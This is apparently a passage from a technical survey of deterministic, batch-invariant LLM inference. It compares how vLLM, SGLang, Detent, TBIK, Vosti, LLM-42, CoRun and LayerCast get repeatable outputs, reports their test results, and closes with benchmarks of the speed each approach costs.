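| Experts | Settings from the nearest row of a table | One built-in configuration | One built-in configuration; refuses unsupported kernels |
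| Sampling | Default sampler | PyTorch sampler | Unchanged |

Both modes therefore use one conservative kernel per operation, which makes kernel selection trivial but slows inference. vLLM has since relaxed its restrictions on the all-reduce. According to its current documentation, the engine keeps its own faster all-reduce enabled, with a fixed GPU order, and processes large inputs in fixed-size chunks.

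vLLM's support for batch invariance has widened quickly. An earlier version of its documentation listed NVIDIA's H-series or B-series data-centre GPUs as a requirement. The current version also covers NVIDIA GPUs back to the A100's generation, several AMD Instinct GPUs, and Intel GPUs, and a vLLM plugin adds support for two series of Huawei's Ascend processors. vLLM still labels the feature a beta. The tested models range from a 0.3-billion-parameter Baidu model to DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and include OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, several other mixture-of-experts models, and models with 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

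SGLang's documentation names fewer models. Its examples are Qwen3-8B, Llama models and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, whereas the first release in 2025 supported only models without experts. The mode runs on NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Ascend hardware. Chunked prefill and seeded sampling work with the FlashInfer, FlashAttention-3 and Triton attention kernels, but prefix caching does not work with FlashInfer. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the mode selects either FlashInfer or Triton if the operator doesn't specify a kernel, so prefix caching may not work by default.

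SGLang's deterministic mode also gives every request the seed 42 unless the request sets its own. Someone who sends the same prompt ten times at temperature 1 without setting seeds will get the same answer each time.

SGLang and vLLM differ on speculative decoding. According to SGLang's documentation, a seed takes effect under speculative decoding only in deterministic mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, a public list of planned work, lists speculative decoding as "nice to have", with the comment "this might be hard". The list may be partly out of date, because it also includes prefix caching, which has already passed tests in vLLM.

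### Testing the modes beyond the batch

Qin and colleagues tested whether the deterministic modes also give identical logits when only the way a request is divided changes. They ran random prompts through vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 and compared complete lists of logits bit for bit. In the chunk test, they prefilled the same prompt in chunks of different sizes. In the prefill and decode test, they generated an answer token by token, then recomputed the logits at each position in a prefill. In the cache test, they processed a prompt from scratch and again after another request had filled the cache. The table shows how many comparisons matched in deterministic mode.

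| Engine and attention kernel | Model | Chunk sizes (of 90) | Prefill and decode (of 384) | Cache reuse (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FlashAttention-3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| vLLM, FlashAttention-3 | Gemma3-4B | 0 | 5 | 11 |
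| vLLM, Triton | Gemma3-4B | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention-3 | Gemma3-4B | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | Gemma3-4B | 70 | 3 | 9 |

SGLang's result on Llama was 3 out of 384 because its Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode. A user whose answers always come from the decode kernel would never notice the difference. It would show when the engine reuses or recomputes part of an answer, or when a training program recomputes the whole answer in one prefill.

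vLLM's Triton kernel has a subtler fault. It processes several tokens as a group, and the grouping determines which blocks of keys it reads for each token. Some of those blocks may lie entirely outside what a token is allowed to see. Reading such a block should change nothing, but it can replace a running maximum of minus infinity with zero, and that affects later rounding.

Gemma 3 is not on vLLM's list of tested models, so its failures don't contradict the documentation. They show that switching the mode on is not enough for an untested model. vLLM left out the prefill and decode test for one listed model that has attention windows like Gemma's.

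### Detent: fixing only what the batch can reach

Xin and colleagues built Detent on the observation that many fast kernels are batch-invariant by themselves, so the engine could keep several of them if the batch stopped influencing which one it chose. The engine could instead switch freely among kernels that agree bit for bit, but there are too many kernels to test. FlashAttention-3 has 18,472 configurations for BF16 and one common attention head size, and measuring each once would take a four-GPU machine almost five days.

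Detent first expresses kernel selection as a program in a restricted form of Python. The programmer marks the inputs that vary while the server runs, such as the number of tokens in the batch and the lengths of the cached texts. The engine uses this program to choose its kernels, so an analysis of the program applies directly to the running server.

Next, Detent fills in everything that is known before serving begins, such as the model's dimensions and the type of GPU, and simplifies the program. This produces a graph of which values depend on which others. For FlashAttention-3 on Llama-3.1-70B, the graph has 8,076 values and 26 outputs, only three of which still depend on the batch.

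A solver then looks for a minimum cut, which is the smallest set of values that blocks every path from the batch to an output. Standard algorithms can find one. Detent turns each value in the cut into a constant, called a pin. In the kernel for the experts, 16 settings depend on the batch, but 14 of them come from whichever row of the settings table the engine selects, so a single pin on the choice of row fixes all 14. Attention, the all-reduce and the experts need three pins each, so Llama-3.1-70B, which has no experts, requires six in total and Qwen3-30B-A3B requires nine.

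Some constants are unusable because some kernels work only under certain conditions. Detent tries candidate values and discards those that violate a condition on any input it tests. It checks the conditions again on each new input while serving. If a condition fails, the engine stops with an error instead of falling back on another kernel, which might round differently.

The final step picks the fastest usable constants for the expected traffic. Detent records a sample workload and models its running time as

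$$T(a) = C + \sum_f T_f(a_f),$$

where $f$ stands for a family of kernels, such as attention, $a_f$ for the constants chosen for that family, and $C$ for all other work. Because the total is a sum, Detent can find the best constants for each family separately. For one workload on Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the search from 1,607,040 combinations to 3,020, of which it needed to time only 76. Tuning a workload took between 10 and 20 minutes.

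The sum is approximate because one family's kernels can slow down another's. Xin and colleagues measured this interaction at up to 1.04 per cent of the running time, so the chosen constants give a running time within 2.1 per cent of the best.

Detent passed the batch tests on its two main models and on eight other combinations of model, engine and number of GPUs. On those eight combinations, the standard engines changed their output in 8 to 16 of the 26 test cells. But Detent's guarantee covers only selection. The operator has to supply batch-invariant kernels, which Detent does not check.

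The guarantee also holds only while the tuning constants stay fixed. On GSM8K, the constants tuned for a low load split the attention sum and those for higher loads did not, so the generated text could differ between the two settings. An operator who retunes a running server must therefore make the change when no batch mixes requests from before and after it.

### Tree-based kernels: the same bits on one GPU or eight

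A batch-invariant engine's output can still change with the number of GPUs. Operators often change that number to suit their hardware, and a training program may divide a model across GPUs differently from the server that generates the texts it trains on. Zhang and colleagues designed tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK) to produce bitwise identical results in all these cases.

Tensor parallelism divides a layer's weight matrix in one of two ways. Some layers give each GPU a share of the output columns. Each output is then a complete sum on a single GPU, and adding GPUs does not regroup it. Other layers divide the sums themselves. With $C$ GPUs, each multiplies its slice $X_i$ of the input by its slice $W_i$ of the weights, and an all-reduce adds the results:

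$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i.$$

In the four-number example, one GPU might compute $((a+b)+c)+d$, while two GPUs compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. A batch-invariant kernel on each GPU can't prevent this, because the grouping changes when the sum is split across GPUs.

TBIK uses one pattern of brackets for the whole sum, inside each GPU and between them. With eight partial products $k_1$ to $k_8$, the pattern is

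$$\big((k_1+k_2)+(k_3+k_4)\big)+\big((k_5+k_6)+(k_7+k_8)\big).$$

A single GPU computes the whole expression. Two GPUs compute one large bracket each, and the all-reduce adds the two results. Four GPUs compute one pair each, and eight GPUs hold one product each. The additions are the same in every case, but they happen in different places. Zhang and colleagues prove this by induction for any power-of-two number of GPUs.

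Inside a GPU, the kernel works like a binary counter, keeping one running total for each level of the tree. When two totals of the same level are ready, it adds them and carries the result up a level. If the number of products is not a power of two, the kernel first adds small groups in sequence. For example, 24 products become eight groups of three, which can be shared among up to eight GPUs. The researchers also had to write their own all-reduce because NVIDIA's communication library uses a tree only between machines and adds in a chain within each machine.

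They tested the kernels on competition mathematics problems, sampling with a fixed seed. Each prompt ran on 1, 2, 4 and 8 GPUs with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, for 12 configurations in total. Qwen3-32B did not fit on one GPU, so it ran in only nine configurations. The table gives the average number of different outputs per prompt on AIME'24.

| Model | Standard BF16 | Batch-invariant kernels | With TBIK added |
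|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.00 | 7.87 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.00 | 7.97 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.60 | 7.20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B (nine configurations) | 9.00 | 6.90 | 1 |

The middle column fits the explanation closely. The batch-invariant kernels produced one text on one GPU and one on two GPUs at every batch size. On four and eight GPUs, the all-reduce still varied with the batch. If all three batch sizes gave different texts there, the total would be 8 texts (1 + 1 + 3 + 3), or 7 for the model that wasn't tested on a single GPU.

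With TBIK, the probabilities of the top five tokens also matched exactly in every configuration. Zhang and colleagues turned off prefix caching for these tests, so the results do not cover the reuse of cached text.

### Vosti: a definition and a proof

Tests can find violations but can't show that none remain. Qin and colleagues therefore specified what a deterministic engine must do, built an engine called Vosti, and proved that it meets the specification.

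Their definition considers only what comes out of the engine. Take two runs $T_1$ and $T_2$ with the same model and configuration, each containing a request with the same prompt and the same initial state of the sampler. Write $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the two requests' outputs, as lists of logits and tokens. The engine is deterministic if

$$v_1 \preceq v_2 \quad\text{or}\quad v_2 \preceq v_1,$$

where $\preceq$ means that one list is the beginning of the other. One request may have got further than the other, but they must agree bit for bit as far as both have got. The definition doesn't mention batches, chunks or caches, so it covers any mechanism that might change the result.

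The proof about the engine requires that, after every step, each stored key and value equals what the model would compute for the same text from an empty cache. An empty cache meets this condition at the start. If the condition holds before a step, the kernels read correct entries and so write correct new ones. The logits then depend only on the request's own text, and the sampler picks the same token from them. By induction, the same is true of every step in the answer.

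Several design choices keep the rule true. Vosti chooses its kernels at start-up based on the model and hardware, and never retunes them. Before reusing cached text, it compares the actual tokens, because two different texts could share a hash. It never overwrites a cache page that requests share, and no request can reuse a page until the step that computes it has finished.

A separate program proves that the kernels are invariant. It compares two runs of the same kernel, such as one with a token in a large batch and one with the token alone. It pairs the operations that affect the token's result and checks that they occur in the same order on equal inputs. For attention, it also proves that blocks the token cannot attend to leave the running sums unchanged, a condition that vLLM's Triton kernel violated.

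The engine has about 14,000 lines of code and 65,000 lines of proof, which a computer checks in under a minute. Vosti matched in all 5,488 test comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models.

The proof assumes that several unverified parts work correctly: the kernel-checking program, the translation of its results into the engine's proof, the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code, and the GPU. The proof for attention also assumes that the stored values contain no infinities or invalid numbers, which Vosti does not check while running. Determinism does not imply correctness either. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy the definition. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not yet support mixtures of experts, so its proof, the strongest assurance available, does not cover the largest models.

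### Where the guarantee ends

All these designs guarantee identical bits for one model, deployment, software version and configuration. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, kernel version, number format and degree of tensor parallelism from their guarantee. Only TBIK guarantees identical bits across different degrees of tensor parallelism.

The hardware restriction is serious for a service with several types of GPU, because its load balancer may send the same prompt to a different type each time. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications in FP32 through cuBLAS on an A100, an L40S and an H100. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, 88 to 99 per cent of the output values differed, but by at most a few millionths of the output's scale. With the researchers' ReproFuse kernels, all seven multiplications gave the same bits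 on all three GPUs.

The prompt also has to stay the same, including the parts that a user never sees. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the instructions to the model. When Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the same question became a different list of tokens, and up to 37.6 per cent of the prompts got different answers on GPUs that would otherwise have agreed. They had to set the date by hand before they could measure anything else.

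## Repeatable outputs from ordinary kernels

A server can also get repeatable results by keeping its ordinary kernels and controlling the shapes of their inputs. Gond and colleagues argue that batch invariance is stricter than repeatability requires, because it imposes one order of additions on every batch size. For repeatability, a given request only has to use the same order each time it runs.

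In the four-number example, the standard kernel adds the numbers in one order when the batch has one row and in another when it has four. If the engine always pads the batch to four rows with dummy data, every request gets the four-row order, however many users are active. This requires no new kernel, but the GPU wastes work on up to three dummy rows.

Padding works only if the kernel is position-invariant, meaning that a request's output doesn't depend on its row in the batch. Gond and colleagues find that most ordinary kernels meet this condition. The last column of the table below adds what an engine that controls shapes must do for each kernel.

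| Operation | Batch-invariant | Position-invariant | What the engine must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication in cuBLAS | No | Yes | Fix the number of rows |
| RMSNorm, default kernels | No | Yes | Fix the number of rows |
| FlashAttention-3 with one split | Yes | Yes | Keep splitting off |
| All-reduce with NVIDIA's multimem method | Yes | Yes | Use CUDA 13.0 or later |
| Tree all-reduce | Yes | Yes | Fix the communication library's settings |
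| Ring all-reduce | No | No | Replace it |

Cankaya's repeated runs, described earlier, support the approach independently. They included mixture-of-experts models with contexts of about 120,000 tokens.

### One request at a time

The simplest way to keep the shapes fixed is to run one request at a time. Each pass then depends only on the request itself, so its log probabilities and text repeat exactly.

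This gives up the throughput of batching. The operator must also turn off prefix caching or restore the same cache before each run, because caching can change the generated text even when requests run one at a time, as in the agent experiment described earlier.

An evaluator who runs prompts singly also tests a slightly different model from the one that customers use, as Wu and Xu point out.

### LLM-42: decode first, check afterwards

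LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues built on SGLang in January 2026, decodes requests in ordinary mixed batches and then checks the results. The design resembles speculative decoding, except that the same model both drafts and checks the tokens. After generating a set number of tokens, the engine replays them together in one fixed-size pass. It releases a token to the user only after the replay has confirmed or replaced it.

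Suppose the window is four tokens long, the last released token is "was", and fast decoding continues with "born", "in" and "New". The replay takes all four tokens as input and computes what should follow each one.

| Input to the replay | Next token in the replay | Next token in fast decoding | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| was | born | born | Releases "born" |
| born | in | in | Releases "in" |
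| in | Queens | New | Releases "Queens", discards "New" |
| New | York | (none yet) | Discards "York", which depends on "New" |

Decoding resumes after "Queens". If all three candidates had matched, the engine would also have released the replay's fourth token. Every replay therefore yields at least one new token, so a request can't get stuck.

Even when fast decoding and the replay produce the same tokens, their keys and values may differ in the last bits, which could change a later token. The engine therefore overwrites the cache entries from fast decoding with those from the replay and removes the entries for discarded tokens.

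LLM-42 does not need to check the first token, because it does not mix the prompts of deterministic requests arbitrarily with others. Every later window has the same size, and the engine pads the last one with dummy tokens. A rollback can shift the windows after it, so the same token may be second in its window in one run and fourth in another. Position invariance makes the result the same in both positions.

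### Window size and grouped verification

A short window underuses the GPU, for the same reason that decoding for one user does. On Llama-3.1-8B, replay took up to 0.75 milliseconds per token with small windows and 0.05 with a window of 512. But a long window wastes more work after a mismatch, because the engine discards every token after it. Recomputed tokens amounted to 6.8 per cent with a window of 32 and 46.4 per cent with a window of 256.

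A simple model reproduces these figures fairly well. If each candidate differs from the replay with probability $q$, independently of the others, the $j$-th candidate survives with probability $(1-q)^j$. The average share of $n$ candidates that the engine discards is then

$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-q)^j.$$

With $q$ at 0.5 per cent, this gives 8 per cent for a window of 32 and 44 per cent for a window of 256. (A window contains one fewer candidate than its length, because its first token is already confirmed.)

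Grouped verification avoids most of this trade-off by replaying short windows from several requests in one pass. Eight windows of 32 tokens give the GPU 256 rows, while a mismatch in one request discards at most 31 of its candidates. The combined pass must also have a fixed shape, because its total number of rows affects how the kernels compute. In Gond and colleagues' tests, passes of 256 tokens divided among 4, 8 or 16 requests worked best.

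The amount of discarded work also depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues ran LLM-42 with a window of 64 and found that it rejected 17.9 per cent of candidates on Qwen3-8B, 24.3 per cent on Qwen3-32B and 45.4 per cent on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The first and last figures correspond to flip rates of about 0.6 and 2.1 per cent by the formula above. They suggest that in the mixture-of-experts model, a tiny change in the router's scores can send a token to different experts, which changes the computation.

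### Who pays, and for what guarantee

Users turn on checking for each request with a flag, which is off by default. Requests without the flag skip the replay, whereas in a batch-invariant engine a single request that needs repeatable output sends the whole batch through the slower kernels. Gond and colleagues expect that only a small share of traffic, such as evaluations, audits and regression tests, will need the guarantee. In their prototype, requests without the flag still slow down a little, because each replay briefly pauses all requests.

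LLM-42 guarantees that the text repeats, but the log probabilities repeat only if the engine reports those from the replay. Xin and colleagues ported LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and found no changed tokens in 87,916 comparisons of deterministic requests.

LLM-42's guarantee does not cover prefix caching. The cached entries for an answer come from replay windows, and a later prefill of the same text may add numbers in a different order. If the engine reused those entries, the result would depend on whether they were still in memory. LLM-42 therefore doesn't share cached entries between requests or between turns of a conversation. It also doesn't yet work with speculative decoding.

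Chu and colleagues' MarginGate reduces the checking further by recomputing a token only when the top two logits differ by less than a threshold. If the recomputed token doesn't match the original, MarginGate replaces the original and its cache entry. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on the MATH500 problems used to choose the threshold.

| Threshold | Tokens checked | Texts identical to the reference |
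|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 97.5% |
| 2.0 | 11.8% | 98.3% |
| 4.0 | 18.6% | 100% |

In theory, a token can flip only if the gap is less than twice the largest logit shift. The largest shift in the calibration runs was 0.91, which suggests a threshold of about 1.8, yet some texts still differed at 2.0, evidently because the calibration runs had missed some larger shifts. For the reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold had to rise to 16, where MarginGate checked half of all tokens. LLM-42's guarantee follows from its design, but MarginGate relies on a threshold that worked on a sample of prompts, and a new prompt could still cause a token to flip at a gap above that threshold.

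### CoRun: fix the shapes in advance

CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues built on vLLM in August 2026, controls the shapes before the model runs, so it needs no checking. It has four rules.

- **Prefill each prompt alone.** A prompt keeps its natural length, since padding all prompts to one length would waste too much work. If it is long, the engine processes it in fixed chunks and finishes it before starting another. Split-KV can stay on here, because the way it divides the text depends only on that request.
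- **Pad every decode batch to one size.** In the tests this was 256, the maximum number of active requests. Masked dummy tokens fill the empty rows, and prefill never shares a pass with decode.
- **Turn split-KV off in decode.** The number of rows is constant, but the lengths of the cached texts are not, and they could change the splits.
- **Tie the random numbers to the request.** They follow it from row to row, as described earlier, and padding uses none of them.

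CoRun also uses a fixed-tree all-reduce. It starts a prompt only if the KV cache has room for the request at its maximum length, because running out of memory later would force the engine to interrupt the request and recompute part of it.

Zhao and colleagues prove by induction that these rules make a request's output independent of the other requests in the batch, its row and the order of arrival. Let $z_t$ be everything step $t$ reads about the request: its prompt, the tokens so far, its cache entries and its random-number state. Take two runs, $A$ and $B$, with the same prompt and seed but different requests in the rest of the batch.

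Prefill happens alone, so both runs perform the same operations on the same numbers, and $z_0^A = z_0^B$. Now suppose that $z_t^A = z_t^B$. Both decode batches, $X^A$ and $X^B$, have $N$ rows after padding. If the request is in row $i$ of the first and row $j$ of the second, and $D_N$ is one decode step, then

$$D_N(X^A)_i = D_N(X^B)_j.$$

The logits and the new cache entries are therefore equal. The random number is equal too, so the engine picks the same token, and $z_{t+1}^A = z_{t+1}^B$.

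The displayed equation is the step that depends on the kernels. The neighbours differ between the two runs, so the proof needs the isolation condition given earlier as well as position invariance. The order of additions must also not depend on what the neighbours contain, and a fixed number of rows doesn't ensure this everywhere. Two of their three test models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts, so even in a batch of exactly 256 tokens, the number that reaches each expert depends on the other users' texts. If a kernel's order of additions depended on that number, the guarantee would fail, and their list of verified operations doesn't include the expert kernels.

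They found no such problem in their test. For each model, they ran 32 prompts one at a time and then together, sampling at temperature 0.6 with a fixed seed, and every token and its log probability matched exactly. But each answer had at most eight tokens, so the test provides little evidence about long texts.

CoRun suits large offline jobs that fill most of the 256 rows. If only one user is active, the other 255 rows are padding. The operator must choose the maximum batch size in advance, because changing it later changes the shape of every decode step and may change the outputs. Zhao and colleagues recommend LLM-42 instead for services with unpredictable traffic or with few requests that need repeatable output.

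### What breaks shape control

Fixed shapes do not help with atomic adds, shared FP8 scales or expert capacity limits, for the reasons given earlier.

Autotuning is a less obvious risk. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) found that reruns of Qwen3-8B with the same kernel selection were identical bit for bit, while a different selection changed the log probabilities about as much as dividing the model among two or four GPUs did. Two copies of a server that tune themselves separately may therefore produce different log probabilities for the same padded batch. An operator can prevent this by saving one set of tuning results and loading it on every copy.

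Xin and colleagues point out that Detent avoids some restrictions of shape control, since it keeps split-KV and reuses cached text across conversation turns.

### LayerCast: smaller errors instead of a fixed order

LayerCast, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2025 as a patch to vLLM, lets the order of additions change but makes the rounding errors much smaller. It stores the linear layers' weights in BF16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before the matrix multiplication, and does all the computation in FP32. Only one layer's weights take up the extra memory at any time.

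Shifts in FP32 are much smaller, so far fewer gaps between the top two logits are narrow enough for a flip. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty reported that, for Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 4.3 per cent of positions had a gap below 0.05 and nearly all FP32 shifts were below 0.000055. If small gaps are evenly spread, roughly one position in 20,000 at most is close enough to flip. Reasoning models can write more than 20,000 tokens per answer, so some of their texts should still change.

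Yuan and colleagues' results for full FP32 fit this. They compared the texts of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B across their twelve configurations.

| Test | Texts that diverged, BF16 | Texts that diverged, FP32 | Average first difference, BF16 | Average first difference, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 99.6% | 5.8% | Token 65 | Token 1,826 |
| Hard programming problems | 100% | 24.4% | Token 44 | Token 5,808 |

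With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4 per cent of texts reportedly diverged on MATH500 across batch sizes and GPU counts. Scores can still change slightly. The next table shows how many of 206 medium-difficulty programming problems were solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Two A100s, batches of 8, 16 and 32 | Four A100s, batches of 8, 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 58, 57, 66 | 61, 59, 56 |
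| LayerCast | 63, 62, 61 | 61, 62, 63 |
| FP32 | 63, 62, 63 | 63, 63, 62 |

LayerCast therefore makes changes in text and scores rare, but it doesn't guarantee identical bits or identical text, so an auditor who compares hashes could not rely on it. Unlike shape control, it also reduces the differences caused by changing the number of GPUs.

According to Yuan and colleagues, full FP32 uses twice as much memory as BF16 and takes twice as long. LayerCast uses 34 per cent less memory than FP32, or about 1.3 times as much as BF16, but it does not save time. When Chu and colleagues timed it on an A6000 GPU with batches of eight, it took 2.3 times as long as BF16 on a model with 1 billion parameters, and 4.5 to 4.7 times as long on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

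## Speed benchmarks: what invariance costs

Published measurements of the slowdown from batch invariance range from almost nothing to a factor of 36. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the benchmarks time, which can be a single operation such as one matrix multiplication, a complete decode step, or a server that receives a stream of requests.

A large slowdown in one operation may hardly matter to the decode step that contains it. Suppose operation $i$ takes a share $f_i$ of an ordinary step, and its invariant version takes $s_i$ times as long. The whole step then takes

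$$R = 1 + \sum_i f_i\,(s_i - 1)$$

times as long. If normalization takes 1 per cent of the step and its invariant kernel takes five times as long, the step grows by only 4 per cent. If matrix multiplications take 60 per cent of the step and their invariant kernels take three times as long, the step takes 2.2 times as long. On a busy server, requests also wait for one another, which can magnify the difference again.

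The table lists the main measurements. One TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second.

| Level and source | Model and hardware | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation, Thinking Machines | Matrix multiplication, one GPU | A range of batch sizes | Invariant kernel about 20% slower than cuBLAS |
| Operation, Gond and colleagues | A layer of Llama-3.1-8B, H100 PCIe | Peak over batch sizes | cuBLAS 527 TFLOPS, invariant kernel 194 |
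| Operation, Zhao and colleagues | Matrix multiplication, GPU not named | Worst of several shapes | Invariant kernel takes 36.2 times as long |
| Decode step, Zhao and colleagues | vLLM, GPU not named | 32 requests of different lengths | Standard 19.4 ms, invariant kernels 88.4 ms, CoRun 32.6 ms |
| Server, Thinking Machines | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1,000 answers of 90 to 110 tokens | vLLM 26 s, invariant 55 s, with better attention kernel 42 s |
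| Server, Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 PCIe | 11 requests, one needing repeatable output | Tokens per second: standard 931, SGLang's deterministic mode 415, LLM-42 911 |
| Server, Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3 and Tencent's Hy3, GPU not named | 300 requests per workload | CoRun's throughput 15 to 324% above vLLM's deterministic mode |
| Server, Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Chats and long documents, up to the standard engine's peak | Latency relative to standard: Detent 1.04 to 1.17, SGLang's deterministic mode 1.59 to 6.34, vLLM's 2.83 to 10.3 |

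### Single operations

Thinking Machines measured a 20 per cent loss and Gond and colleagues measured a 63 per cent loss. The shape of the multiplication, the GPU and the speed of the cuBLAS baseline can explain the difference, but not the design of the kernels, since both tests used Thinking Machines' Triton kernels. Gond and colleagues timed the last multiplication in Llama-3.1-8B's feed-forward block on an H100 PCIe card. There, cuBLAS uses two techniques that the Triton kernel doesn't: a hardware unit copies blocks of data into a core's fast memory in the background, and some threads fetch data while others calculate.

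An invariant kernel could use both techniques, because neither requires changing the order of a sum. cuBLAS also has split-K, but split-K helps mainly with small batches, and the 527 TFLOPS figure is a peak. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to missing optimization rather than to invariance itself.

Timings by Xin and colleagues support this reading. They recorded the matrix multiplications in their serving tests and ran them through both cuBLAS and DeepGEMM, the DeepSeek library that Detent uses. On average, DeepGEMM took 0.99 times as long as cuBLAS on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 1.02 times as long on Llama-3.1-70B. Detent's all-reduce took 1.10 and 1.16 times as long as the standard one, respectively. Together, the two replacements increased GPU time per token by 0.6 per cent on the Qwen model and 2.8 per cent on Llama.

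*DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of its invariant kernels as minimal but gives no timings for them. The timings above support that description for matrix multiplication, at the matrix shapes used in two other models, but they don't cover DeepSeek's two attention kernels.

The 36.2-fold slowdown comes from an extreme matrix shape. Zhao and colleagues found that the slowdown was larger for longer sums and smaller for layers with more outputs. With tiles 128 columns wide, a layer with 128 outputs fits into a single tile for any batch of up to 128 requests. An invariant kernel without split-K then runs the whole computation on one core, while cuBLAS can spread the same sums over dozens. On a GPU with 132 cores, a 36-fold slowdown is possible even if both kernels are well written.

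Dividing a model among GPUs makes narrow shapes more common. A layer with 4,096 outputs has 32 tiles on one GPU, but splitting its columns among eight GPUs leaves only four tiles on each. A speed loss measured on one GPU may therefore understate the loss for a large model.

The slowdown for small operations also depends heavily on the implementation. Gond and colleagues compared two invariant versions of RMSNorm with SGLang's default kernel. The Python version took up to seven times as long as the default, while the Triton version from Thinking Machines took up to 1.5 times as long.

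### One decode step

In Zhao and colleagues' test of a decode step, the invariant kernels took 4.6 times as long as the standard ones. CoRun, which keeps most of the standard kernels and pads the batch to a fixed size, took 1.7 times as long. If every step took as long as the one tested, each of the 32 users would get 52 tokens a second with the standard engine, 11 with the invariant kernels and 31 with CoRun.

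In their breakdown of a decode pass of Qwen3-235B-A22B, batch invariance added between 8.6 and 19.2 milliseconds to each of four groups of matrix multiplications, and 14.0 milliseconds to attention. It added only 0.2 milliseconds to RMSNorm, although in separate tests the invariant kernels for such small operations took 2.1 to 5.6 times as long as the standard ones.

The multiplication that produces the logits added 0.9 milliseconds. It has one output for each of roughly 150,000 vocabulary tokens, which gives enough tiles to keep every core busy. Its small slowdown is therefore consistent with the explanation that the slowdown depends on the shapes of the matrices.

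SGLang's deterministic mode came much closer to standard speed in Xin and colleagues' tests. On five multi-GPU deployments, its decode step took between 1.36 and 2.00 times as long as the standard engine's. Detent's took between 0.996 and 1.10 times as long, even when the standard engine used an additional optimization that merges the all-reduce with neighbouring operations. Zhao and colleagues tested different models and engines, so the ratios can't be used to rank the systems, but they do show that an invariant decode step need not take four times as long as a standard one.

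### Whole servers

The Thinking Machines server test initially took 2.1 times as long with batch-invariant kernels as with default vLLM. A better attention kernel reduced the ratio to 1.6. Thinking Machines attributes much of the slowdown to vLLM's FlexAttention integration, which had not been heavily optimized. Later systems have improved on this early result.

In Gond and colleagues' test with eleven requests, requiring repeatable output for just one cut SGLang's total throughput from 931 tokens a second to 415. Each user's speed dropped from about 85 tokens a second to 38. With the same mix of requests, LLM-42 kept the total at 911.

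The same deterministic mode lost less speed in offline tests, where the engine always had plenty of requests to batch. Over eight workloads of 4,096 requests each, its throughput was 24 to 36 per cent lower than the standard mode's. Fixed tiles waste less computation when a batch has enough rows to fill them, which may explain part of the difference.

CoRun's gain of 15 to 324 per cent is measured against vLLM's deterministic mode, so it doesn't show how close CoRun comes to standard speed. Zhao and colleagues' run with Qwen3-235B-A22B gives a better idea. It used 300 requests from a trace of Azure OpenAI traffic, with up to 256 active at once. The standard engine finished in 37 seconds and the deterministic mode in 124. CoRun spent the first 30 seconds only on prompts, because it processes them one at a time, and then decoded at up to 83 per cent of the standard engine's peak rate.

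On Hy3, CoRun cut the average time to the first token by 51.8 per cent and the average time per later token by 48.6 per cent, compared with the deterministic mode.

CoRun's gains were smallest on the Azure trace. A few of the trace's answers are very long, so at the end of the run CoRun was padding a single request to 256 rows. In a separate test with one active request, CoRun became slower than the deterministic mode once the padded size exceeded 64 rows.

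Turning off split-KV during decode reduced standard throughput by 15 to 41 per cent when prompt lengths varied, but by only 1 to 9 per cent when they were similar. Processing prompts separately reduced throughput more. This loss was smaller with longer prompts, because a long prompt gains little from sharing a pass with others.

CoRun was faster than the standard engine in one case, DeepSeek-V3 with 4,096-token prompts and 128-token answers. The speedup came from CoRun's scheduling, which never mixes prefill and decode in one pass, rather than from repeatable output itself. The standard scheduler often mixed them, which prevented DeepSeek-V3's attention kernels from using CUDA graphs, recorded sequences of GPU operations that start with a single command.

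### How queues inflate the ratios

The largest ratios in the table come from servers that could not keep up with their traffic. Consider the simplest textbook queue, in which a server handles one request at a time and both the arrivals and the service times are random. If a request needs $S$ seconds of service on average and $\lambda$ requests arrive per second, the average time from arrival to completion is

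$$W = \frac{S}{1 - \lambda S}.$$

When 0.4 requests arrive per second, a server that needs one second to process each request finishes the average request in 1.7 seconds, including time in the queue. A server that needs two seconds finishes it in 10, so halving the server's speed makes users wait six times as long. At 0.5 arrivals per second or more, the slower server can't keep up, and the average wait depends mainly on how long the test runs.

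A language model server handles many requests at once, so the formula does not apply exactly, but Gond and colleagues measured the same effect. On ShareGPT, a collection of real chats, SGLang's deterministic mode had 36 per cent lower throughput offline, so a fixed job takes about 1.6 times as long. The latency gap was wider when requests arrived over time.

| Requests per second | Median latency, standard | Median latency, deterministic | Ratio |
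|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.15 s | 4.64 s | 2.2 |
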